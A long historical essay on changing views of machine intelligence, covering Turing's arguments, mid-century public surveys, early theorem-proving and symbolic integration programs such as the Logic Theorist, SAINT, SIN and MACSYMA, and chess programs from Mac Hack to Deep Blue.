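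Turing replied to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel its thoughts, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. Few people want to go that far. We normally assume that other people think, and we ask a student questions to find out whether they understand something or have merely memorized it. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine in this way about a sonnet that began by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day," which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

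This reply works well against the claim that a machine could never show understanding, but less well against Jefferson's demand for feeling. We have reasons besides conversation for thinking that other people feel things, since they have bodies and brains like ours, and a machine that answers well may lack whatever produces feelings in us. Turing admitted that there was something of a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think we had to solve it before asking what machines could do. He and Jefferson were partly talking about different things, since a machine could pass Turing's examination on sonnets and still fail Jefferson's test, and we couldn't tell from its poem whether it felt anything.

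Turing also discussed Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could originate nothing. He took it partly as a claim that machines can never surprise us, and replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had done his own calculations carelessly. He thought the objection rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, Babbage's demonstration formula, x² + x + 41, gives forty primes in a row, and few people who know the formula foresee that the next value, 1,681, is 41 × 41.

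Turing knew that surprising people was a weak test of a machine's originality, because a critic could always credit the creative act to the person who was surprised. His more ambitious answer was that a machine might learn. People might write a program that imitated a child's simpler mind instead of an adult's, then educate it, and the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside. He agreed with Hartree's earlier point that Lovelace's remark about Babbage's machine did not rule out building one that thought for itself.

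Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

### What people told interviewers

In May 1963 Robert Lee, a sociologist who worked for the computer maker IBM, directed interviews with a cross-section of 3,000 Americans. He described the results in *The Social Implications of Information Processing*, a 1966 issue of the trade magazine Datamation, and published a technical account in 1970. Few of the people interviewed had ever seen a computer. Lee found two attitudes towards computers. The more common was that they were beneficial tools for business, science and the space programme. The other was an uneasy feeling that they were autonomous thinking machines.

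A person's enthusiasm for the computer as a tool did not predict whether they would also find the idea of a thinking machine disturbing, and many people felt both. The unease had less to do with losing jobs to automation than with the idea that a machine could do what people had thought only a human mind could do. Lee also found that the public had little idea of the programmer's role in telling the machine what to do, and he suspected that the industry's own enthusiasm was partly to blame.

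Lee's 1966 article contains no percentages, so we can't tell from it how many Americans believed that computers think. The wording of the interviews also makes the second attitude hard to interpret. According to Martin, the statements people could agree with included that computers "can think like a human being thinks" and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". To agree that the machines were strange, people had to accept the newspapers' name for them.

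The clearest figures come from Canada. In June 1971 interviewers working for the federal government visited 1,030 homes, and the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports the results. The interviewers asked whether the computer was "an intelligent machine, a very efficient mathematical machine, or just another appliance". Sixty per cent chose the mathematical machine, 19% the appliance and 16% the intelligent machine. Fewer than half of that last group, or 7% of the whole sample, considered it more intelligent than the average person.

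But people had to choose one answer, and someone who thought the computer both mathematical and intelligent might well have picked the first. On the separate statements, only 14% agreed that computers can think the way humans can, and 77% disagreed. Yet 35% agreed that computers can make some important decisions better than people, and 53% that there is almost no limit to what computers can do. So a good many Canadians saw almost no limit to what computers could do but didn't believe they could think like people. A survey that asked only about limits or only about thinking would have made the public seem either more awed or more sceptical than it was.

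In the United States, *Time* magazine and AFIPS, a federation of computing societies, also surveyed the public in 1971. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), which seems to summarise that survey, reports that most Americans thought computers were improving life. Martin lists the survey among those in which a significant number of people still regarded computers as awesome thinking machines, but doesn't say how many.

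David Ahl, who ran a magazine for computer enthusiasts, repeated some of the AFIPS questions in 1975 and published the results in Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). He received 843 replies from the United States and Germany. Among adults, 73% agreed that "computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe", compared with 61% of students and people aged 20 or under. Ahl did not ask whether computers think.

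The last survey, Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983), reported that Australians worried about losing their jobs, being dehumanised and the control that computers might have over their lives. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade, since North Americans in a 1970 study had seen computers as either a beneficial tool or an awesome thinking machine. But that study was apparently Lee's, with interviews from 1963, and Martin dates the Australian survey to 1981, so the comparison was between two different countries about eighteen years apart.

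The one direct comparison over time also has problems. Creative Computing reports that 54% of American adults agreed in 1971 that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and that only 37% of Ahl's adults agreed four years later. The fall of 17 points is too large to be chance, but it may show only that people who had used computers minded them less. About a third of Ahl's respondents had training or experience with computers, while in Canada only 13% had claimed any direct contact with one. Some of Ahl's respondents were also German. (Ahl describes 36% of his sample as young people, but his table has 543 young people and 300 adults.)

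None of this evidence can settle whether people came to think computers less intelligent between 1946 and the early 1980s. That would take repeated surveys asking similar samples the same question about thinking. The pollster Louis Harris surveyed Americans for an insurance company in the late 1970s, but *US weighs computers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, highlighted his results on privacy and the quality of life.

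### Did familiarity lower people's opinion of the machine?

Lee thought that familiarity made people less uneasy about computers. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who had encountered them indirectly, through their work or friends, were less uneasy than the rest. He found almost no unease among people who used the machines directly. The psychologist Ulric Neisser studied about 60 users of a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and noticed that they hardly ever thought of it as human.

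The Canadian figures show a similar pattern. In the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1971), a companion volume, 24% of the least fearful group had direct contact with a computer, compared with 11% of the most fearful. Professionals and managers, who had the most contact, were the least likely to choose "intelligent machine", at 10% compared with 17% of manual workers. But they were also better educated and better paid, and people who already liked computers may have sought them out, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from contact. Fear is also a poor measure of how intelligent someone thinks a machine is, because a person may stop being afraid of a computer and still think it is clever.

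The Canadian researchers interviewed a few teenagers, and some of them spoke of the computer as one more useful appliance, like a kitchen stove. But only 57% of Ahl's young respondents agreed that computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks, compared with 80% of the adults. If growing up with computers lowered people's opinion of them, we would expect more of the young respondents than the adults to agree.

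The pocket calculator seems the most likely reason arithmetic stopped impressing people. During the 1970s it became cheap enough for schoolchildren to own, and it is hard to be awed by a device that you keep in a drawer and that only does arithmetic. But it seems that no one surveyed people in those years about whether owning a calculator had changed their view of computers. Lee's interviews took place before pocket calculators existed, and the Canadian interviews took place when calculators were still a novelty.

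Some people had a low opinion of machine arithmetic well before then. In 1958 Time's *Machines with Experience* called computers "half-witted prodigies", much as Binet might have described Dase. The article covered a conference where the mathematician Marvin Minsky complained that people were very reluctant to call a machine intelligent once they could see how simple it was, even though simple machines often did things we would call intelligent if a person did them.

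## How did programs learn to prove theorems and do calculus, and why did that stop being called AI?

Pupils can get the right answer in arithmetic by correctly following the procedures they are taught. Proofs and integrals are harder to teach because students learn which steps are allowed, but no rule for choosing the next one. Students who choose well seem to have a judgement that others lack, so a machine that chose well would seem to have something that Leibniz's and Babbage's machines didn't. Between 1955 and 1967, several people wrote programs that could do this, but they disagreed about whether the programs had judgement or the task didn't require it.

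### The Logic Theorist

In December 1955 Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon, a social scientist in Pittsburgh, designed a program called the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw, also of RAND. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, people usually date the birth of artificial intelligence from it. (It was not quite the first program to prove theorems. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, mentions one that Martin Davis wrote in 1954 for the arithmetic of addition, but Davis never published the results.)

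The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. They belonged to its simplest part, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Theorem 2.45, for example, says that if "p or q" is false, then p is false:

not-(p or q) implies not-p

The Logic Theorist worked backward from the goal, searching the axioms and theorems it already had for one that ended in the same form. For the goal "not-(p or q) implies not-p", it found "if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A", whose second half matches the goal if A is p and B is "p or q". The program then only had to prove the first half, that p implies "p or q". This was already on its list, so the proof was complete. If it hadn't been, the program would have made it a new goal and repeated the search.

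Usually several theorems matched, each giving a different new goal, and those goals led to others. The possibilities multiplied too fast for the program to try them all, so it picked the promising ones using rules of thumb, such as trying only theorems that resembled the goal. This method is called heuristic search.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. Most of its failures came from running out of time or memory. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* gives more weight to one proof, which was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote it up with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it. Russell took news of the program well, and replied to Simon that he wished he and Whitehead had known a machine could do the work before they wasted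 ten years doing it by hand.

Simon claimed much more for the program than that it could prove 38 elementary theorems. According to the Psychology Wiki, he told a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas, and he later wrote that they had solved the mind-body problem by explaining how matter can have the properties of mind. He made these claims because he and Newell thought that people also solve problems by searching with rules of thumb, so a program that did the same would be a working model of at least some human thought.

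### Wang proves the same theorems by plodding

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs at an IBM laboratory. The first proved over 200 theorems, all those in the first five chapters of *Principia*, in about 37 minutes. Reading in the theorems and printing the proofs took more than 34 of those minutes. Wang (1960) reports in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that his program needed less than half a minute of computing to prove the 52 theorems that had been given to the Logic Theorist.

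Wang's program broke a theorem into simpler parts to check whether anything could make it false, rather than imitating a person looking for a proof. Theorem 2.45 would be false only if "p or q" were false while p was true. But "p or q" is false only when both p and q are false. So p would have to be both true and false, which is impossible, and the theorem holds. Each step removes one "and", "or", "not" or "if", so the process always ends. If the statement isn't a theorem, the process ends with a counterexample.

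Wang's program proved this theorem in about three seconds, including printing, while the Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes. It proved theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had given up on after 23 minutes, in six seconds. The programs ran on different computers, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Wang wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken". They had defended their approach by estimating that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45, but Wang complained that they had chosen a particularly bad procedure for the comparison.

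Wang knew that people would call the comparison unfair because the two approaches were basically different, but he still thought it exposed a fundamental weakness in the other approach. His result counts against the idea that a machine needs something like human thought to prove these theorems, though it reveals little about how students find proofs, since no student uses his method. Wang gave the program only the statements of the theorems, as Davis (2011) points out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, so it was not just checking Whitehead and Russell's work.

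The next five chapters of *Principia* deal with "all" and "some". Logicians had proved in the 1930s that no procedure can settle every question of this kind, but Wang's third program proved 139 of the 158 theorems he took from these chapters. To his surprise, every one belonged to a simple class that a procedure can settle. The chapters were easier than they looked, which nobody had noticed until someone tried to mechanise them. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that by July 1960 a newer machine had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours coding them.

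Wang called this "buying originality with plodding" and hoped it would one day produce difficult new theorems. He accepted that cleverer strategies would matter where no efficient procedure existed. His second program generated and tested about 14,000 logical statements in an hour and kept around 1,000 theorems that were supposed to be non-trivial. Most were trivial, because Wang had no good way to specify in a program what makes a theorem interesting.

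### A program that passed freshman calculus

Of the two halves of calculus, only differentiation is easy to mechanise. It means finding a function's rate of change, and a few rules cover every formula that students meet. By 1963 a differentiation program a few lines long was a standard exercise for people learning LISP, the language of AI research, and nobody thought such programs were intelligent. Joel Moses, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote one that differentiated 2x as 0·x + 2·1, so he had to add more rules to turn this into 2.

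Integration goes the other way, from the rate of change back to the function. Students learn a table of simple integrals and tricks for turning hard ones into simple ones. James Slagle wrote a program to solve integrals for his doctoral thesis under Marvin Minsky, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (1961). He called it SAINT, for Symbolic Automatic Integrator.

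His best-known example is

∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx

SAINT first checked whether the integral was in its table. It wasn't, and none of the safe steps, such as taking out a constant or splitting a sum, helped. So the program turned to its heuristic steps. The expression 1 − x² suggests substituting x = sin y, because 1 − sin² y is cos² y. The bottom of the fraction becomes cos⁵ y, dx becomes cos y dy, and the integral reduces to

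∫ sin⁴ y/cos⁴ y dy = ∫ tan⁴ y dy

There was more than one way to continue. Substituting z = tan(y/2), a standard trick, gives 32z⁴/((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴), which is worse than what we started with. Substituting z = tan y gives z⁴/(1 + z²), which division turns into z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²). Those three pieces are easy to integrate, and putting tan y back for z gives

(tan³ y)/3 − tan y + y

The last step is to replace y by arcsin x. SAINT kept a list of unsolved subproblems and worked next on the one that looked simplest, judging by how deeply its functions were nested. A sensible student would avoid the fraction with the 32 in roughly the same way.

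Slagle reported that SAINT solved 52 of the 54 MIT problems it attempted, at an average of two minutes each, and put it at about the level of a good college freshman. The comparison is fair for integration, but the freshmen also had to read the question and work out that it called for an integral, while SAINT was given the integral.

SAINT also searched less than the theory behind it would suggest. According to MIT lecture slides (2019), it created an average of about five subproblems for each of 84 problems, and only about one of the five went unused. At a typical point, only about one rule applied. The rules of thumb may have been excellent, or examiners may have set problems with one natural route. Either way, SAINT's success came mostly from having the right tricks and little from choosing among them.

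### Moses argues for knowledge instead of search

When Moses asked Minsky in 1963 to supervise his work on a better integration program, Minsky said no. By then he wanted each student to take AI into a new field, and Slagle had already done integration. Only two years after SAINT, integration was losing its appeal as AI research, even though there were still many integrals that no program could solve.

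In his memoir *My Life* (2007), Moses recalls that after some months of studying SAINT, he decided that it generated too many subproblems, especially with trigonometric functions, and that search was the wrong foundation for AI in general. He asked colleagues whether a program could find Einstein's theory of relativity by searching from a few axioms, and they said that in principle it could. Moses thought it silly to ignore everything else physicists know, but people told him that using knowledge beyond the axioms was like cheating.

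Moses's own program, SIN (for Symbolic Integrator), had three stages. The first looked for an expression whose derivative also appeared in the problem, apart from a constant factor. In x·e^(x²), the derivative of x² is 2x, which is twice the x in front, so the integral is e^(x²)/2. Moses estimated that this stage would solve about 80% of the problems people meet in practice. The second stage identified the form of the problem and picked one of eleven specialised methods. The third, slower stage handled only the problems that the first two couldn't solve. Each subproblem was simpler than the one before, so SIN always stopped, while SAINT could in some cases have searched for ever.

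Slagle was not impressed, and sent Moses a dozen integrals that he said SIN couldn't do. Moses was depressed for a few days before he thought of trying them. SIN solved each in under a second, using only its first stage.

In February 1967 Moses presented SIN at Carnegie Mellon, Newell's university, and told the audience that Newell and Simon's programs simulated novices instead of experts. Newell questioned him for 45 minutes and asked what he would do if he were lost in a forest. Moses eventually answered that he would search if he had to, but would use a better way out if he knew one.

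Both men had a point. Experts in a familiar field do seem to recognise what to do without much searching, much as chess masters rely on tens of thousands of remembered positions. But Newell was asking about unfamiliar problems, for which there is no stock of methods, and coping with those is part of general intelligence. SIN was better than SAINT at integrals partly because Moses had done the hard thinking about them in advance.

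Moses still regarded SIN as AI. In a thesis passage quoted in slides from another MIT course, he said he wanted a program that behaved like "our conception of expert human integrators". He was arguing about what intelligence consists of, and he still aimed to build it into a machine.

### The Risch algorithm

Even an expert can't always tell whether a difficult integral needs a cleverer trick or has no solution. Mathematicians call the functions in a first calculus course elementary. These functions combine powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, and some of them have integrals that aren't elementary. The British mathematician G. H. Hardy conjectured in 1905 that no procedure could always determine which. Moses spent much of 1964 trying to prove something similar, until he heard that Daniel Richardson had already done it, with a proof that depended on including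 absolute value among the functions.

For the usual functions, Hardy was largely wrong. In 1969 the American mathematician Robert Risch published an algorithm that decides whether an elementary function built from exponentials and logarithms has an elementary integral, and finds the integral if there is one. Trigonometric functions are included because complex numbers turn them into exponentials. The algorithm relies on Joseph Liouville's proof in the 1830s that any elementary integral can use only the functions that appear in the original, plus some logarithms.

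The function e^(x²), which is the easy example above without its x, shows how this helps. By Liouville's theorem, its integral would have to be q·e^(x²), where q is a polynomial or a ratio of two polynomials. Differentiating that gives (q′ + 2xq)·e^(x²), where q′ is the derivative of q. So we need

q′ + 2xq = 1

If q is a polynomial, 2xq contains a higher power of x than q′ does, so nothing cancels it and q′ + 2xq can't equal 1. If q is a fraction, it becomes infinite where its denominator is zero, and there q′ grows too fast for 2xq to cancel it. So no q works, and e^(x²) has no elementary integral. But if the function to integrate is (1 + 2x²)·e^(x²), the right-hand side becomes 1 + 2x², and q = x solves the equation, so the integral is x·e^(x²).

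Risch's algorithm handles more complicated functions in a similar way, removing one exponential or logarithm at a time and solving equations for the unknown parts. It doesn't guess, and if it finds no elementary integral, that proves none exists. SAINT could never prove this, because its search might miss an integral that does exist. Roots made the problem much harder, and Risch gave only an outline of that case in 1970. The algorithm also depends on testing whether complicated expressions equal zero, which no program can do for every expression.

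### From AI laboratory to mathematical software

In July 1968 Moses, William Martin and Carl Engelman started work on MACSYMA, a symbolic algebra program, which manipulates formulas exactly. Wikipedia's *Macsyma* credits Moses with its method for calculating integrals, which combined SIN's heuristics with Risch's algorithm. People from Hawaii to Cambridge, England, used MACSYMA over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

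Martin and Fateman, who both worked on MACSYMA, still wanted it to become a mathematical co-worker. They guessed that a mathematician knows about 10,000 facts, since a student who learned four an hour, four hours a day, would collect some 12,000 in four years. MACSYMA had perhaps 500, so they thought it needed about 20 times as many. According to the same MIT course, it grew to have 5,000 operations, but these were independent of each other and driven by the user. MACSYMA could integrate, factor and solve equations, and the user decided which of these to do and why, much as Prony's algebraists had decided for his workers.

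In his memoir, Moses gives several reasons why people like him drifted away from AI, including his quarrel with search and the difficulty of finding a job. In 1966 a young computer scientist looking for a post at MIT told Moses he planned to call himself a systems researcher, because MIT would hire systems researchers but not AI people. A community for this work was also forming outside AI. Jean Sammet of IBM brought together people who were writing programs for algebra, and at her 1966 conference Moses met a physicist who needed such programs for particle calculations and researchers from Bell Laboratories who used them in engineering theory. These users wanted correct answers and did not care whether the program reached them as a person would.

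This is one man's account, written forty years later, and he had strong opinions about the people he left behind. The change was also gradual. Many people counted MACSYMA among the first expert systems, the programs full of specialist knowledge that dominated AI in the 1980s. But Fateman (1982), looking back, had already put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks when describing its goals. Maple, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Stephen Wolfram's Mathematica, released in 1988, used many of MACSYMA's ideas and were sold as mathematical software. Students now use such systems to check their homework. Symbolic computation had long been a field of its own by the time Corless, Norman and colleagues (2025) wrote about its history.

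Integration probably lost its standing mainly because there was now a general method for it. Differentiation had never impressed anyone, because students could do it by following rules, while integration took judgement. Once programmers had rules for both, that difference was gone. Minsky's loss of interest in 1963 doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it came before Risch's algorithm. But researchers also move on from a problem once somebody has shown that it can be solved.

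### Four colours and the Robbins conjecture

Two later proofs solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. One was of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. People had been trying to prove it since 1852, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois did so with a computer.

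They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. Working largely by hand, they showed that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer then showed that the map couldn't contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would always extend to the whole. So no map needs five colours. The computer's part took over a thousand hours, and nobody could check it by hand.

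Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof. The journal's editors wanted a second, independent program to confirm the results, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that trusting a computer brought something like experimental evidence into mathematics. Few people thought the dispute was about whether the machine was intelligent, though Appel and Haken wrote that their program had begun to surprise them with strategies cleverer than their own. The dispute faded as mathematicians got used to computers, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, in which a program checked every step, including those people had done.

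The Robbins conjecture got a different reception. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to yield all the laws of "and", "or" and "not". Two say only that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is

not-(not-(x or y) or not-(x or not-y)) = x

Nobody could prove that they were enough, although Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the problem and gave it to his students. In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days. It substituted equations into one another to produce new ones, simplified them and threw away those that grew too long. Steve Winker, also at Argonne, had already shown that deriving any one of a few simpler conditions would be enough, and EQP derived one. Mathematicians could check the proof by hand.

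*The New York Times* reported EQP's proof in December under the headline "With Major Math Proof, Brute Computers Show Flash of Reasoning Power", and suggested that people would have called the proof creative if a person had found it. The newspaper had some justification, because Appel and Haken had planned their proof and used the computer to check cases, whereas no one at Argonne knew in advance what EQP's proof would look like. Wang had hoped for this kind of originality, achieved by plodding through more equations than a person could bear to.

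But EQP handled only equations of this kind, so it couldn't have done Slagle's integral, nor could SAINT have proved theorem 2.45. A person who settled a question that Tarski couldn't answer would almost certainly be able to do both, and to explain why the question mattered. Unlike the large language models that now prove theorems, each of these programs could work only in the one branch of mathematics or logic it was written for. MACSYMA was the exception, covering several branches because its programmers had written a separate part for each.

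## Why was chess thought to need a general mind, and what did chess and Go programs show?

In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won two games against one of the strongest chess computers of the day. He then said no computer would ever beat the world champion, because such a computer would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which he considered impossible. In 1997 he lost a match to a computer that could play chess but could not read.

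Kasparov expected skill at chess to bring every other mental skill with it, much as the teacher expected of her pupil's skill at mathematics. Several founders of AI research agreed. Unlike him, they thought a machine could become champion, so they concluded that such a machine would have the other mental skills too.

### What a chess machine was supposed to prove

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, wrote the first paper on programming a computer for chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He admitted that the problem might have no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with others, such as translating languages or orchestrating a melody. Chess had precise rules and a definite goal, and people generally believed that playing it well took thinking. Shannon therefore argued that a good chess program would force us either to accept that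 thinking can be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", though he didn't say which he would choose.

Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written the Logic Theorist, said in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, points out that they also required the machine to find its good moves in something like the way a person does, and that programmers soon dropped this condition.

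In a 1957 lecture written with Newell and quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, as did the theorem prediction if the Robbins conjecture counts as important.

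In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was more cautious about dates, but in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he still guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. If you asked it for a game, he wrote, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding this far-fetched even then.

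It was still a reasonable guess. Shannon had calculated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Since no machine could search them all, it seemed that a strong one would need to know what to ignore, as a master does. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, one considered just 44 positions before deciding on a move, and nobody could say how he had picked them.

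But a program could search only a tiny fraction of the game and still examine millions of times more positions than a master does. Shannon recognized this and advised against modeling a program on human players. He thought a computer should rely more on "brutal calculation" than people do, but doubted that calculation would be enough unless the program was also quite selective about which moves it examined.

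### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

The best-known sceptic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared Simon's predictions with the programs that existed. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960 and had not improved since. Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

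Dreyfus thought that the programmers had misunderstood how people play. He argued that a good player is dimly aware of the whole board and feels drawn to the part that matters, without checking the pieces one by one. He called this fringe consciousness and believed that digital computers couldn't have it. He therefore put chess and Go among the activities in which any significant progress would require an entirely different kind of computer.

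Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and a strong chess player, soon began work on a better program. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he gave it fifty rules of thumb based on his own knowledge of the game. In 1967 the program, Mac Hack VI, became the first to beat a person in an official tournament. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI researcher Seymour Papert recalls with open pleasure how he arranged for Dreyfus to play it and watched him lose. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's own sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

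The game settled very little, because Dreyfus was a weak player. He had called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, considers him a beginner. But Papert also had a serious argument, which began by asking whether Dreyfus would call Greenblatt's program a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because the program couldn't beat the champion, then he was only denying that computers would surpass nearly everyone. If he said yes, then his method of finding the limits of computers had already failed once. Papert also complained that Dreyfus judged every possible digital computer by the puny machines of the 1950s and never asked what one a million times as powerful might do.

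That complaint was justified, because much of the later progress in chess came from more powerful computers. Dreyfus's account of human players was more accurate than his forecast. The masters de Groot studied did consider few moves, but a computer didn't have to play as they did.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones. Shannon suggested giving White 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracting Black's total and making small corrections for things like weak pawns. A positive score favours White, and a negative one favours Black. These scores make sense only when the position is quiet, because halfway through an exchange of queens one player seems to be a queen ahead.

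The program also has to look ahead. Suppose that White has three possible moves, that Black has three possible replies to each, and that the nine resulting positions have these scores:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −6 | +4 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the best score in the table, +9, but Black would choose the first reply and leave White with −7. So White should assume the lowest score in each row and choose the row whose lowest score is highest, which is A. Programmers call this minimax, since White takes the maximum of the minimums. To search further ahead, the program scores the last positions it can reach and works backwards, taking the lowest score wherever it is Black's turn and the highest wherever it is White's.

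The program can skip some of this work. Once it knows that A is worth +1, it looks at the first reply to B and finds −7. Black can always choose that reply, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program ignores them. The first reply to C scores +5, so the program checks the second, which scores −6, and it can then ignore the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine and still makes the same choice. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon with it, but also says that John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno each invented it independently.

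Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the program examines good moves first. If it had started with B, then C and A, it would have had to score all nine positions. The savings grow quickly with depth. With 30 legal moves at every turn, three moves by each player lead to about 730 million positions, and a machine that scored a million a second would need 12 minutes. If it always examined the best move first, it would need to score only about 54,000, which takes a twentieth of a second.

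A chess master ignores moves that look pointless, whereas alpha-beta pruning ignores only moves that cannot affect the choice, which requires no understanding of chess. Early programs also discarded moves that looked bad, but according to *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), programmers largely gave this up around 1969 because their programs sometimes discarded good moves. They then relied more on speed. A program that stops searching at a fixed depth can miss a disaster one move later, and a faster computer can search one move deeper.

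### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue took this approach further than any machine before it. Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the 1997 version had 30 processors and 480 chips built only for chess. An ordinary computer needed up to 40,000 instructions to process one position, while each of these chips processed at least 2 million positions a second. Keeping so many chips busy at once was hard, but the machine examined about 200 million positions a second. Its designers tried to include every rule for judging positions that they could find in chess books, and to remove the weaknesses that grandmasters had exploited in earlier machines.

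Kasparov first played Deep Blue in February 1996. He lost the first game but won the match 4–2. Davis thought Kasparov won by stepping back from the game, working out the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them, which Deep Blue could not do to him.

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, in New York in May 1997, and lost the second. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and strengthened its position instead. Kasparov had not believed that a computer would play like this, and he hinted that a person had intervened. He resigned the game, but analysts soon found that he could have drawn. A columnist in the Washington Examiner described the game as a lightning flash that revealed "the terrors to come". The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov played an opening move too early, and Deep Blue sacrificed a knight and won in 19 moves. The sacrifice was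 the decisive move of the match, and Deep Blue took it from a library of openings that people had prepared rather than finding it by search.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Six games are too few to show which player was stronger, especially since Kasparov lost his nerve, but later programs removed any doubt that computers could play better than people. Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that a chess app on a phone could be stronger than Deep Blue.

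### Did Deep Blue think?

Slate (1997) collected explanations for Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue. Kasparov mostly blamed himself, insisting that fear and exhaustion had beaten him. Others replied that he usually won by destroying his opponents' composure, so Deep Blue had beaten him by his own method. One newspaper described the machine in human terms, crediting it with "unshakable calm". After the first game in 1996, Kasparov had written that he sensed a new kind of intelligence across the board. Years later he compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

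Hofstadter had been wrong about chess, but he did not conclude that Deep Blue was intelligent. After the first game in 1996, The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In his view, Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, just as people can fly without flapping wings.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because its wings don't flap. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent because he thought it knew a great deal about a very narrow subject. When people told him that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, since we are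 unaware of most of what our minds do. But he suspected that grandmasters search in some other way.

An aeroplane flies no matter how it stays in the air, and anyone who judges thinking by its results in the same way should side with McDermott. But when we call a chess player a good thinker, we usually expect to see the same thinking elsewhere. Deep Blue couldn't apply its calculations even to simple questions about chess. Davis wrote that it could not have told you whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. McDermott could accept this because he had claimed only that Deep Blue was intelligent about choosing moves. So he and Hofstadter disagreed more about what "intelligent" means than about what Deep Blue could do.

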